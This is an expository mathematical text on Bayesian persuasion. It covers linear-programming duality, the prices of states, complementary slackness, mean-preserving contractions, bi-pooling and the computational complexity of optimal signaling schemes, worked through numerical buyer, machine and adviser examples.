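Take any obedient direct scheme with joint masses x(a, ω). For each recommended action a and each alternative b, pick a number λ(a, b) ≥ 0. The left-hand side of an obedience constraint is never negative, so we can multiply it by λ(a, b) and add it to the sender's payoff without lowering the total. Doing this for every constraint gives

Σ x(a, ω) v(a, ω) ≤ Σ x(a, ω) w(a, ω),

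where both sums run over all actions and states, and

w(a, ω) = v(a, ω) + Σ_b λ(a, b) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)].

Next, for each state ω, let y(ω) be a number that is at least w(a, ω) for every action a. Replacing w(a, ω) with y(ω) cannot lower the right-hand side. The masses in state ω add up to μ₀(ω), so the right-hand side becomes Σ μ₀(ω) y(ω). No scheme can earn the sender more than this, a result called weak duality.

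The dual program finds the lowest such ceiling:

- minimize Σ μ₀(ω) y(ω), summed over the states,
- subject to y(ω) ≥ v(a, ω) + Σ_b λ(a, b) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] for each action a and state ω,
- λ(a, b) ≥ 0 for each pair of different actions.

The dual program has one variable for each constraint of the obedience program and one inequality for each joint mass. By strong duality, the lowest upper bound that the dual gives on the sender's payoff equals the sender's best payoff. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Duality Theory I* (2009) prove this for any linear program that has an optimal solution, and the obedience program always has one.

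The table shows w(a, ω) for each recommendation in the buyer example at the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with λ = 1/2 for product 1 against buying nothing, λ = 1 for product 2 against buying nothing, and λ = 0 for the other four comparisons.

| Recommendation | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy product 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Buy product 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
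| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price y(ω), the highest in the column | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The ceiling is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9. The seller's scheme earns 0.9, so it is optimal. Anyone can check this proof with a few multiplications, without knowing how we found the prices.

### What the two kinds of price measure

If there are 1,000 buyers in the proportions of the prior and none knows his own state, the seller earns 900 from them. One more buyer in state 2 would raise this to 903, because she could sell product 2 to him and, on average, to half of another buyer from state 0. One more buyer in state 0 would add nothing, since she already recommends buying nothing to 400 of them. If the number of buyers is fixed, replacing a state 0 buyer with a state 2 buyer gains her 3, the difference between the two states' dual prices.

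These prices are exact only over a limited range. The seller could lose 400 of her 600 state 0 buyers without lowering her payoff, but each further loss would lower it by 1. With 300 buyers in each state, she is exactly at this limit, and both (0, 1.5, 3) and (1, 1, 2.5) solve the dual. An extra state 0 buyer then adds nothing to her payoff, while losing one lowers it by 1.

The number λ(a, b) measures how much the seller would gain if a recommendation were slightly easier to make credible. Suppose a third party paid the buyer a small bonus, worth ε in expectation, for following the recommendation to buy product 2. The seller could then add probability ε/2 of state 0 to that recommendation, since each unit of probability lowers the buyer's payoff by 2. She would earn 2 per unit, for a total gain of ε, so λ = 1. The same bonus for product 1 would gain her ε/2.

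So w(a, ω) is the sender's payoff from recommending a in state ω, adjusted up if this makes the recommendation more credible and down if it makes it less credible. In state 0, a sale of product 2 earns the seller 2 but lowers the buyer's payoff from obeying by 2, for a net value of 0. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022), in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, interpret the dual in the same way for a receiver who chooses a number. In their model, the price of a state is at least the sender's full value from assigning that state to any action.

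### Testing a proposed scheme

Weak duality used two inequalities. A scheme reaches the ceiling exactly when both hold with equality, which requires two conditions, together called complementary slackness:

- If λ(a, b) > 0, the obedience constraint for a against b binds.
- If x(a, ω) > 0, then y(ω) = w(a, ω).

An obedient scheme and a list of prices that satisfies the dual's inequalities are both optimal if and only if they meet these conditions. The lecture notes UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* point out that one can therefore work out the prices from a guessed solution and so check the guess. For a signaling scheme, the procedure is:

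1. Check that the scheme is obedient and that its masses add up to the prior.
2. Set λ(a, b) = 0 wherever the receiver strictly prefers a to b after the recommendation a.
3. Write the equation y(ω) = w(a, ω) for every recommendation the scheme uses in each state, and solve for the unknowns.
4. Check that every λ is nonnegative and that y(ω) ≥ w(a, ω) for the recommendations the scheme does not use.

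If some solution passes step 4, the scheme is optimal. If none does, it is not.

For the seller's best scheme, the constraints on "buy nothing" are slack, so w is 0 for that recommendation and y(0) = 0. In state 0 she sometimes recommends each product, which gives 1 − 2λ = 0 for product 1 and 2 − 2λ = 0 for product 2. So λ is 1/2 for product 1 and 1 for product 2, as used above, and these values determine the prices of states 1 and 2.

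The earlier scheme that earned 0.8 is not optimal. It discloses state 1 truthfully, so the buyer strictly prefers product 1 when the seller recommends it, and λ must be 0 for that recommendation. Then w is 1 for product 1 in state 0, which exceeds y(0) = 0. The seller can improve the scheme by recommending product 1 in state 0, which earns 1 per unit of probability until the buyer becomes indifferent.

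Complementary slackness gives another proof that the best scheme at this prior is unique. In states 1 and 2, only the suitable product reaches the price, so an optimal scheme recommends only that product. The two purchase constraints must also bind, which fixes the masses in state 0.

At the prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the only positive λ is 1/2, for product 2 against buying nothing:

| Recommendation | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
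|---|---|---|---|
| Buy product 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buy product 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price y(ω) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The ceiling is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.45, the payoff found earlier. This time complementary slackness allows more than one optimal scheme. The seller must never recommend "buy nothing" and must always recommend product 2 in state 2. The binding constraint requires the product 2 recommendation to also include a total probability of exactly 0.15 from states 0 and 1. If t of this comes from state 0, then 0.15 − t comes from state 1, and t can be anything from 0 to 0.1. These are all of her optimal direct schemes, and the two found earlier have t = 0.1 and t = 0.

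### Prices as a plane over the beliefs

The obedience constraints drop out of the dual if we state it in terms of beliefs. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, look for prices such that

Σ q(ω) y(ω) ≥ v̂(q) for every belief q,

and choose the prices with the lowest average at the prior. The left-hand side is a plane over the belief simplex whose height at each corner is the price of that state. The dual therefore finds the plane that lies on or above the sender's value function and is lowest at the prior.

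To see that the two versions agree, take prices y and λ that satisfy the earlier inequalities and a belief q at which the receiver takes action a. Averaging the inequalities for a with weights q(ω) gives

Σ q(ω) y(ω) ≥ Σ q(ω) v(a, ω) + Σ_b λ(a, b) Σ q(ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)].

The last term is nonnegative because a is a best choice at q, so the plane is at least as high as v̂(q). Conversely, if a plane lies on or above v̂, then over the region C_a it is at least as high as the sender's payoff from a. By Farkas's lemma, a linear inequality that holds wherever finitely many others hold is a nonnegative combination of them. Here the weights on the receiver's preference inequalities are the numbers λ(a, b).

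A scheme is optimal if and only if some such plane touches v̂ at every belief the scheme induces. The prices (0, 1.5, 3) give the plane 1.5p₁ + 3p₂, one of the three planes whose minimum is the concave closure. It touches v̂ at the three beliefs the seller's scheme induces.

Dworczak and Kolotilin explain the plane with a production analogy based on work by the mathematician David Gale. A producer owns a stock of resources, which are the states, in the amounts given by the prior. Each belief is a production process that uses up states in the proportions of the belief and earns v̂. A wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock as cheaply as possible, at prices high enough that no process earns more than the states it uses would sell for. For example, the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3) uses states worth 2 and earns 2, so the seller can use it. The belief (0, 1/3, 2/3) also earns 2, but it uses states worth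 2.5, so using it would waste state 1.

The plane can be used to test whether full disclosure is optimal. If it is, the plane must touch v̂ at every corner of the simplex, so the prices must equal the sender's payoffs at those corners. For the seller this gives the plane p₁ + 2p₂, whose height at (1/3, 0, 2/3) is 4/3, below her payoff of 2. Full disclosure is therefore suboptimal at every prior that gives all three states positive probability.

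### When no prices exist

With finitely many states and an interior prior, optimal prices exist even if the receiver has infinitely many actions. The concave closure V has a supporting plane at the prior, which touches the graph of V there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The plane cannot be vertical, because a vertical plane through an interior prior has beliefs on both sides and would cut through the graph. The prices are the plane's heights at the corners, which are therefore finite.

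At the edge of the simplex, the supporting plane can be vertical. Suppose there are two states, the receiver picks a number equal to his probability p for state 1, and the sender earns the square root of that number. Then V(p) = √p, which rises infinitely steeply at p = 0. If the prior probability of state 1 is 0, the best payoff is 0, so y(0) would have to be 0 and y(1) would have to be at least 1/√p for every positive p. No finite number satisfies this. Deleting the impossible state solves the problem. The problem never arises with finitely many actions, because V then has finitely many flat pieces.

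If there are infinitely many states, every prior is on the edge in the relevant sense, and there may be no optimal list of prices. For example, let the state be a number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. The sender earns 1 if the receiver believes that the state is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/2, and earns 0 otherwise. States 0 and 1 have probability zero under the prior, so no scheme earns her anything. The prices of these two states must average at least 1, and prices must vary continuously with the state. If prices spike at 0 and 1, narrowing the spikes brings the total cost as close to 0 as we like, but never to 0, so no list of prices is optimal.

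Even here the two programs have the same value, as Dworczak and Kolotilin prove for every upper semicontinuous v̂. They also prove that optimal prices exist exactly when V does not rise infinitely steeply from the prior. This holds whenever v̂ changes at a bounded rate, but with finitely many actions it usually doesn't, because v̂ jumps when the receiver switches actions.

### Why a state can be worth more than it earns

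The prosecutor convicts every guilty defendant and earns 1 for each, but the price of guilt is 2 because an extra guilty defendant also makes outcome g more credible, which lets her convict one more innocent defendant. The price of innocence is 0, even though she convicts 3/7 of innocent defendants.

The buyer example has the same pattern. The table gives amounts per unit of probability on each state, at the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

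| State | Payoff under full disclosure | Payoff earned under the best scheme | Price | Price minus payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The prior-weighted average of the last column is zero, because the prices and the payoffs both have a prior-weighted sum of 0.9. The prices of the states that make sales possible in state 0 include the value of those sales. At the prior (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the payoff in state 0 is 1 under one optimal scheme and 2 under another, while the price is 1 under both.

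A state's price is at least the sender's payoff in that state under full disclosure. If a is the receiver's best action in state ω, every term u(a, ω) − u(b, ω) is nonnegative, so w(a, ω) is at least v(a, ω). The price y(ω) is at least w(a, ω), so it is also at least v(a, ω).

### The value of a data record

*The Value of Data Records* (Galperti, Levkun and Perego, 2022) uses these prices to measure how much an online platform gains from the data it holds on each customer. The platform is the sender, and a seller who sets prices is the receiver. The states are types of customer record, and the number of records of each type replaces the prior. Only the proportions affect the seller's beliefs, so the total can vary, as it did with the 1,000 buyers.

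In their main example, a customer's record reveals whether she would pay 1 or 2 for a product that costs nothing to make, and more customers would pay 2. Suppose there are 100 low records and 300 high ones, and the platform wants to maximize the customers' surplus (what they would pay minus what they do pay). Without information, the seller charges 2, which earns 600, while charging 1 would earn 400, and no customer gets any surplus. The platform does best by pooling all 100 low records with 100 high ones. In this group the seller earns 200 at either price, so it charges 1. The other 200 customers pay 2.

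The total surplus is 100, and all of it goes to customers with high records, but a low record is worth 1 to the platform and a high record is worth 0. This is because another low record would let the platform add one more high customer to the group offered the low price, while another high customer would pay 2. Galperti and colleagues call the difference between a record's value and its payoff a pooling externality. It arises even when one customer's record reveals nothing about another's preferences. If the platform cares about the seller's profit at least as much as about the customers' surplus, it discloses everything, and each record's value equals its payoff.

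The value of a customer's record need not rise with what the customer would pay. If customers would pay 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the seller would charge 3 without information, their records are worth 1, 2, 0 and 1 respectively.

Galperti and colleagues propose these values as a benchmark for paying people for their data. If a court ordered the platform to compensate customers according to the surplus it earned from their records, customers with high records would get everything and those with low records nothing, the reverse of what the records are worth. Galperti and colleagues leave open whether the court should correct this. The benchmark covers only the platform's gain, not the seller's or the customers'.

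The prices also determine the platform's demand for data. Because V is concave, the price of a type of record never rises as the platform adds more of it and keeps the rest of the database fixed. Galperti and colleagues call this the scarcity principle, but their manuscript states it too strongly, for any two databases in which the type's share differs. The buyer example is a counterexample, because the price of state 1 is 1.5 at the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and 2 at (0.05, 0.25, 0.7). State 1 is more common at the second prior, where the buyer always buys product 2.

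Concavity also means that merging two databases never hurts the platform. Merging strictly helps exactly when no single list of prices is optimal for both. Suppose the seller serves a second group of 1,000 buyers, with 100 in state 0, 600 in state 1 and 300 in state 2. If the buyers know which group they are in, she earns 900 from the first group and 1,450 from the second, or 2,350 in total. If they don't, she earns 2,700, because she can persuade the first group's spare state 0 buyers to buy by pooling them with buyers from the second group.

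## When can a problem with many states be reduced to a few averages?

The linear programs and their dual variables grow with the number of states. In many problems, however, the players' payoffs depend on the receiver's belief only through one or two averages, such as the expected state. We can then replace the belief simplex with a line or a plane, but we must replace Bayes plausibility with a stronger condition than requiring these averages to equal their prior values in expectation.

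### Regions in the space of averages

Suppose that each state is a number ω and that the receiver's payoff from each action is linear in the state, u(a, ω) = k_a ω + c_a. His expected payoff at belief q is then k_a m + c_a, where m = Σ q(ω) ω is his posterior mean. Mensch notes that an expected payoff can depend on the mean alone only if the payoff is linear in the state. The mean also determines the choice of a receiver who minimizes the squared distance between his action and the state, since −(a − ω)² = 2aω − a² − ω² and the −ω² term is the same for every action.

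Suppose the receiver's payoff from each action a is k_a ω + c_a, where ω is the state. If the mean of his belief is m, he prefers a to b when (k_a − k_b)m ≥ c_b − c_a, which holds on one side of a cutoff. Each action is therefore best on an interval of means, however many states there are. If the sender's payoff from each action is also linear in the state, or does not depend on it, her value function depends only on m and can be written ṽ(m).

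The same reduction works with several averages. Each state then has a list of numbers, the receiver's payoffs are linear in the list, and the action regions are polytopes in the space of average lists. The buyer example already has this form, because p₁ and p₂ are averages of two variables that equal 1 when the product suits the buyer and 0 otherwise. With three states this does not reduce the dimension. But suppose there are 1,000 customer profiles, each giving the probability that product 1 suits the buyer and the probability that product 2 does, and that at most one product suits him. The beliefs about profiles fill a simplex with 999 dimensions, yet the buyer still needs only two averages. In the plane of these averages, his regions are the same two triangles and pentagon.

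### Why the average alone is not enough

The concave closure of ṽ at the prior mean does not always give the sender's best payoff, even though ṽ depends on only one number. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with an example. The states are −1, 0 and 1, the receiver minimizes the squared distance between his action and the state, and the sender's payoff is the square of the receiver's action. (The article gives the set of actions as [0, 1], but it should be [−1, 1] because the calculation needs negative actions.) The receiver's best action is his posterior mean, so ṽ(m) = m².

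With a uniform prior over the states −1, 0 and 1, full disclosure is optimal because m² is convex, and it earns the sender 2/3. The concave closure of m² between −1 and 1 is constant at 1, but the sender cannot reach that value. Since the prior mean is 0, earning 1 would require posterior means of −1 and 1 half the time each. A posterior mean of 1 requires certainty that the state is 1, which is possible at most a third of the time, and the same is true of −1.

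The closure over the mean is still an upper bound, because the posterior means under any scheme average to the prior mean. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains from persuasion if and only if the closure of ṽ is above ṽ at the prior mean.

To see why, suppose the closure is higher. Then there are weighted beliefs whose means average to the prior mean and whose average payoff is higher than the payoff without disclosure. Their average belief μ̄ has the same mean as the prior but may be a different belief. As in the earlier test for a gain, we can extend the line from μ̄ through the prior to a belief μ′ slightly beyond the prior. This belief also has the same mean, so the sender earns the same there as without disclosure. She can now split the prior between μ′ and the original beliefs, gaining on average from the original beliefs and losing nothing at μ′.

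In the three-state example, μ̄ is (1/2, 0, 1/2). The prior is a mixture of μ̄, with weight 2/3, and μ′ = (0, 1, 0), with weight 1/3, which gives full disclosure. Mixing in μ′ lowers the payoff from 1 to 2/3, still above the 0 from no disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof also covers several averages.

### Mean-preserving contractions

A distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior if we can get it by dividing the prior probability into portions and moving each portion to its average. A signaling scheme does this, because each signal's portion consists of some probability from each state, and the posterior mean is the average of that portion. The distributions of posterior means that the sender can induce are therefore exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the prior.

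*Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* (Whitmeyer and Whitmeyer, 2019) gives an example with states 0, 1/2 and 1. The table shows how four signals divide the prior probabilities.

| State | Prior | Signal with mean 1/6 | Signal with mean 1/2 | Signal with mean 3/4 | Signal with mean 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
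| Total | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With n states, any contraction with more than n means is a mixture of contractions with at most n means each. Here the sender could toss a coin that lands heads with probability 4/7, then use the means 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 after heads and 1/6, 1/2 and 3/4 after tails.

We can also test a distribution of means without finding a scheme. Let F(t) be the prior probability that the state is at most t, and G(t) the probability that the posterior mean is at most t. Then G is a mean-preserving contraction of F if and only if

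∫ G(t) dt ≤ ∫ F(t) dt for every x,

where both integrals run from the lowest state to x, with equality when x is the highest state. Each integral is the average amount by which the mean, or the state, falls short of x. The equality at the top says that the means average to the prior mean.

If there are finitely many states, the inequality only needs to be checked at those states. Between neighboring states the right-hand side is a straight line and the left-hand side is convex, so if the inequality holds at both ends, it holds in between. With three states, only the inequality at the middle state needs checking. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, an even split between means of −1 and 1 falls short of 0 by 0.5 on average, while the state falls short by only 1/3, so the split is impossible. In the table, the means fall short of 1/2 by 0.1 on average and the state by 0.15, so the inequality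 holds.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, represent this test graphically by plotting the left-hand integral against x. Under no disclosure, the curve stays at 0 up to the prior mean and then rises with slope 1. The curve equals the right-hand side under full disclosure, and every convex curve between these two comes from some scheme.

Kamenica uses the picture for a state distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and a sender who earns 1 if the posterior mean is at least γ. The curve's slope just to the left of γ is the probability that the mean is below γ, so the sender wants that slope to be as small as possible. For γ above 1/2, the best curve follows the full-disclosure curve up to 2γ − 1 and then continues along the tangent at that point. This tangent meets the no-disclosure curve at γ. The sender reveals the states below 2γ − 1 and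 pools the rest, which have mean γ.

### Intervals with one mean or two

To persuade optimally, a sender sometimes has to pool an interval of states into two posterior means instead of one, which is called bi-pooling. *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) studies states that fill an interval, with a prior that gives no single state positive probability. It proves that some optimal scheme always divides the interval into pieces and, in each piece, either reveals the states or pools them into one or two posterior means. Conversely, every distribution of posterior means that such a scheme produces is the only optimal one for some sender.

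The proof resembles the earlier argument for removing signals. Suppose an interval contains three posterior means, and the integral inequality holds with equality at both endpoints and strictly between them. The sender can move a little probability from the middle mean to the outer two, or the reverse, without changing the average. Both changes are feasible if they are small enough, because the inequality is strict inside the interval. The original distribution is a mixture of the two results, so the sender can do just as well using only distributions with at most two means in each such interval.

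For an example where bi-pooling is necessary, suppose a machine's quality ω is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A buyer gets ω − 0.6 from the basic model, 2ω − 1.4 from the premium model and 0 from buying nothing. He buys the basic model if his expected value of ω is at least 0.6 but below 0.8, and the premium model if it is at least 0.8. The seller earns 1 on the basic model and 2 on the premium one.

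If the seller pools only whole intervals, she sells the premium model in the states above some z, and their mean is at least 0.8 only if z is at least 0.6. The interval for the basic model then runs from 1.2 − z to z, so she earns 2(1 − z) + (2z − 1.2) = 0.8 for every such z. She also earns 0.8 by selling only the basic model.

She can earn 0.9 by bi-pooling the states above 0.4. In these states she recommends the premium model with probability (ω − 0.4)/0.6 and otherwise the basic one. Each recommendation has probability 0.3, and the posterior mean is 0.8 after the premium recommendation and 0.6 after the basic one. No scheme does better. The function p(m) = max(0, 5m − 2) is never below ṽ, so under any scheme the average of ṽ(m) is at most the average of p(m). Because p is convex, the average of p(m) is at most the average of p(ω), which is 0.9. Here p(ω) is the price of state ω.

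The seller could reach the same two means without randomizing, by recommending the basic model for qualities between 0.45 and 0.75 and the premium model for the rest of the pool. But then she would recommend the premium model for a machine of quality 0.42 and the basic one for a machine of quality 0.7. Arieli and colleagues point out that such reversals might lead a bank to sue a rating agency that rates it below a bank with riskier assets, or lead banks to take more risk to get a better rating. They prove that there is always an optimal scheme without reversals, meaning that a higher state never makes a high posterior mean less likely. The seller's randomized scheme has this property, since a better machine is more likely to get the premium recommendation.

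The theorem does not apply directly when there are finitely many states, because each state then has positive probability. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (Wang, 2026) shows which part still holds. Any distribution of means divides the space of averages into convex cells, and no scheme that induces the distribution moves probability out of a cell. In one dimension these cells are the intervals described above. A distribution that is not a mixture of others still has at most two means inside each interval, but the converse fails when states with positive probability lie on the boundaries of cells. For example, if −1 and 1 are equally likely, a scheme that reveals the state half the time and nothing otherwise has means of −1, 0 and 1. Only 0 lies inside the interval between −1 and 1, so the distribution meets the two-mean limit, yet it is a mixture of full disclosure and no disclosure.

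### Several averages and power diagrams

With several averages, the condition is that, for every convex function φ, the average of φ over the posterior means is at most its average over the states. Mathematicians call the distributions that satisfy it fusions of the prior. No list of integral inequalities is available to replace this condition, as there is with one average.

Kleiner and colleagues study fusions of a prior that has a density over an n-dimensional region. They prove that if a fusion has finitely many means and is not a mixture of other fusions, we can divide the region into convex pieces so that probability stays within each piece and the means in each piece are affinely independent. Each piece therefore has at most n + 1 means, which is two on a line and three in a plane.

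Kleiner and colleagues consider senders whose payoff changes at a bounded rate as the means change. They show that a fusion with finitely many means is the unique optimum for some such sender if and only if there is a power diagram that meets two conditions: the fusion keeps probability within each cell, and no other fusion that does so uses only the same means. This diagram divides the states according to which ones the sender may pool together, whereas the earlier power diagrams divided beliefs according to the receiver's actions.

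The cells of the diagram are the areas where the price function is linear. Like p in the machine example, this function is convex and made of linear pieces, and it touches the sender's payoff at the means she induces. If the sender pooled states from different pieces, their average price would exceed the price at their mean, and the scheme would fall short of the upper bound.

A cell of the power diagram may need more than n + 1 means. In one of Kleiner and colleagues' examples, the states are uniformly distributed on a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. The sender pools the right half at its center and the left half at four means, the corners of a smaller rectangle. This fusion is the unique optimum for some sender, although four points in a plane are never affinely independent. The two lower means are at a quarter of the height and the two upper ones at three quarters. These heights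 are as far apart as possible, so the states pooled at the lower means must be exactly those in the lower half of the left square, and the states pooled at the upper means those in the upper half. Cutting the square between these halves would give two pieces with two means each, but together with the right half they would not form a power diagram, because the cut ends in the middle of the side that the left and right halves share.

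By the recommendation principle, if the receiver has m actions, some optimal scheme induces at most m posterior means, however many states or averages there are. Kleiner and colleagues also prove that the sender's problem then has a solution in two stages. She first divides the states into convex pieces. She then solves an ordinary persuasion problem within each piece by taking the concave closure of ṽ over that piece alone. Her payoff is the average of each closure's value at its piece's mean, weighted by the pieces' probabilities.

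The machine example shows how this corrects the closure over the whole range. At the prior mean of 0.5, the closure of ṽ on the interval from 0 to 1 is 1.25, which the seller cannot reach. The states above 0.4 have probability 0.6 and mean 0.7. At that mean, the closure over this piece is 1.5, halfway between the payoffs at 0.6 and 0.8. The seller earns nothing from the states below 0.4, so the total is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, as before. Finding the right pieces is hard because they depend on both the prior and ṽ.

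Without a limit on the number of actions, an optimal scheme may need infinitely many means. In an example by Wang, a platform recommends products to a consumer. Each product has a value to her and earns the platform a commission if she buys it. Value and commission are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The consumer's private cost of buying has the same distribution, and she buys if the expected value x₁ is at least her cost. The platform's expected payoff is therefore x₁x₂, where x₂ is the expected commission.

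We can write this payoff as [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4. The platform wants the expected sum of value and commission to vary as much as possible and the two expectations to be equal. Revealing only the sum achieves both, because value and commission are then equal on average. This earns 7/24, or about 0.29, while both full disclosure and no disclosure earn 0.25. The platform pools high-value, low-commission products with low-value, high-commission ones, as in Rayo and Segal's model. Each possible sum gives a different pair of means, and any optimal scheme must induce all of these pairs.

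## How hard is the optimal scheme to compute?

If the input lists every state, action and payoff, a computer can find an optimal scheme in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. This is because the obedience program is a linear program with |Ω||A| variables, and computers can solve any linear program in polynomial time.

However, a short description of a problem can define a very large number of states. Suppose the receiver chooses among ten products, and each is independently a bad, fair or good match for him. We can describe the problem with a probability, a sender payoff and a receiver payoff for each of the three types of each product, which is 90 numbers in total. But a state specifies the type of every product, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and the obedience program has 590,490 variables. With thirty products, there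 are about 206 trillion states. Computer scientists call such descriptions succinct, and Chen notes that standard questions about networks also become much harder when the networks are described this way.

A sender in this position only needs an algorithm that takes the state that has occurred and draws a recommendation with the right probabilities, so she does not have to write out her whole scheme. Dughmi and Xu find that whether such an algorithm can run in polynomial time depends on how the input describes the prior. They consider independent actions with identical distributions, independent actions with different distributions, and an arbitrary prior that the sender can only sample.

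### Identical actions

Suppose there are n actions, and each independently has type j with probability q_j. An action of type j gives the sender a payoff of ξ_j and the receiver a payoff of ρ_j. The financial adviser's problem is an example, with two stocks that are each low, moderate or high.

Since the actions are interchangeable, renaming them turns one optimal scheme into another. Averaging over all possible renamings gives an optimal scheme that treats every action alike and recommends each with probability 1/n. Two short lists then describe everything that matters to the players:

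- x_j is the probability that the sender recommends a given action and that action has type j.
- y_j is the probability that she recommends a given action and a given other action has type j.

Dughmi and Xu call these lists the scheme's signature. They satisfy x_j + (n − 1)y_j = q_j. The sender earns n Σ ξ_j x_j, and all the obedience constraints reduce to one, Σ ρ_j x_j ≥ Σ ρ_j y_j.

The adviser's best scheme, which tosses a coin unless exactly one stock is moderate, has this signature:

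| Type | Prior q | Recommended stock, x | Other stock, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Moderate | 1/3 | 5/18 | 1/18 |
| High | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

The formula for the sender's payoff gives 2 × 5/18 = 5/9, as before.

Only some values of x come from a scheme. For example, the adviser cannot raise x to 1/3 for moderate stocks, because she would then have to recommend both stocks whenever both were moderate. Dughmi and Xu find exactly which x are possible by treating actions as bidders in a single-item auction, where recommending an action corresponds to selling to that bidder. The ratio x_j/q_j is the probability that a bidder of type j wins. Auction theorists call these probabilities, taken together, the auction's reduced form.

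Kim Border proved in 1991 which reduced forms are possible. For every set S of types, the probability that the winner's type is in S can be at most the probability that some bidder's type is in S:

n Σ x_j ≤ 1 − (1 − Σ q_j)ⁿ,

where both sums run over the types in S. For the set containing only "moderate", this says that the adviser's payoff is at most 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so her scheme is optimal.

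With m types there are 2^m sets of types, but only m of them need checking, namely the type most likely to win, the two most likely, and so on. The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program whenever there is a fast way to find a violated constraint, so it finds the best x. Auction algorithms then turn the reduced form into a rule for picking the winner. This gives an exactly optimal scheme in time polynomial in the numbers of actions and types.

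In *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020), Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues solve a wider class of problems without using auctions. They assume only that swapping the types of two actions never changes a state's probability, so the types may be correlated. For example, the receiver may know which products are on offer but not which is which. In such problems, a scheme that treats the actions alike is obedient exactly when the receiver's overall payoff is at least his payoff without information. A single inequality of this kind is also enough for any problem with two actions.

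As a result, some optimal scheme maximizes the same weighted sum of the two players' payoffs in every state. The algorithm tries each weight at which two types tie, and one weight between each neighboring pair of these, and solves a small linear program for each. The adviser's coin toss does not follow this pattern when one stock is low and the other high. If she recommended the high stock instead, she would still earn 5/9, while the investor's expected short-term return would rise from about 1 to about 1.22.

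In another example, one product pays 1 to the sender only, one pays 1 to the receiver only, and one pays nothing to either. The products are in random order. The sender can recommend her favorite with probability 2/3 and the receiver's with probability 1/3. He gets 1/3, as he would without information, and she gets 2/3. (Gradwohl and colleagues give her best payoff as 1/3, but their own theorem implies 2/3.)

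The algorithm also works if the sender has only k signals for n actions, and she then keeps at least k/n of her payoff. Without symmetry, having too few signals can make it NP-hard even to get within a constant factor of the optimum. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Signaling about each action separately

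Dughmi and Xu also give a simpler but not quite optimal scheme for identical actions. It drops Border's inequalities and solves the remaining program, which has only two variables per type. The sender then marks each action "high" or "low" independently, using "high" with probability x_j/q_j for an action of type j.

The smaller program has a value of 2/3 for the adviser. She marks every moderate stock "high" and each of the others "high" with probability 1/4. A stock marked "high" is moderate with probability 2/3, and the investor slightly prefers it to one marked "low". At least one stock is marked "high" with probability 3/4, so the adviser earns 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, a little less than the optimal 5/9.

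With n actions, each gets the "high" mark with probability 1/n, so the probability that at least one gets it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is more than 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If no payoff is negative, the sender earns at least this share of the smaller program's value, which is at least as high as her true optimum. Several colleagues could run the scheme without talking to each other, each knowing about only one product.

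### Different actions

If each action has its own distribution of types, renaming the actions no longer turns one optimal scheme into another. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimal payoff is then #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

The proof starts from the Khintchine constant of a list of numbers, which is the average absolute value of their sum when each number gets a random sign. For 1, 2 and 3, the absolute value of the sum is equally likely to be 6, 4, 2 or 0, so the constant is 3. Fifty numbers have more than 10¹⁵ sign patterns, and computing the constant is known to be #P-hard.

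Dughmi and Xu connect this constant to persuasion in two steps:

1. Let each sign be the type of an action, and consider schemes that send two signals with probability 1/2 each. The signatures of these schemes form a polytope. The Khintchine constant is the maximum of a linear function over it, and the scheme that reports the sign of the total reaches this maximum. Maximizing linear functions over the polytope is therefore #P-hard, and so is testing whether a given point belongs to it.
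2. For any point to be tested, they construct a persuasion problem with one safe action and n risky ones. The safe action pays the sender a tiny ε and the receiver nothing. The players' payoffs from each risky action add up to zero, so telling the receiver which risky action is best only helps him at her expense. She needs just two signals, one for the safe action and one for a risky action. She can earn at least (ε − 1)/2 exactly when the point belongs to the polytope.

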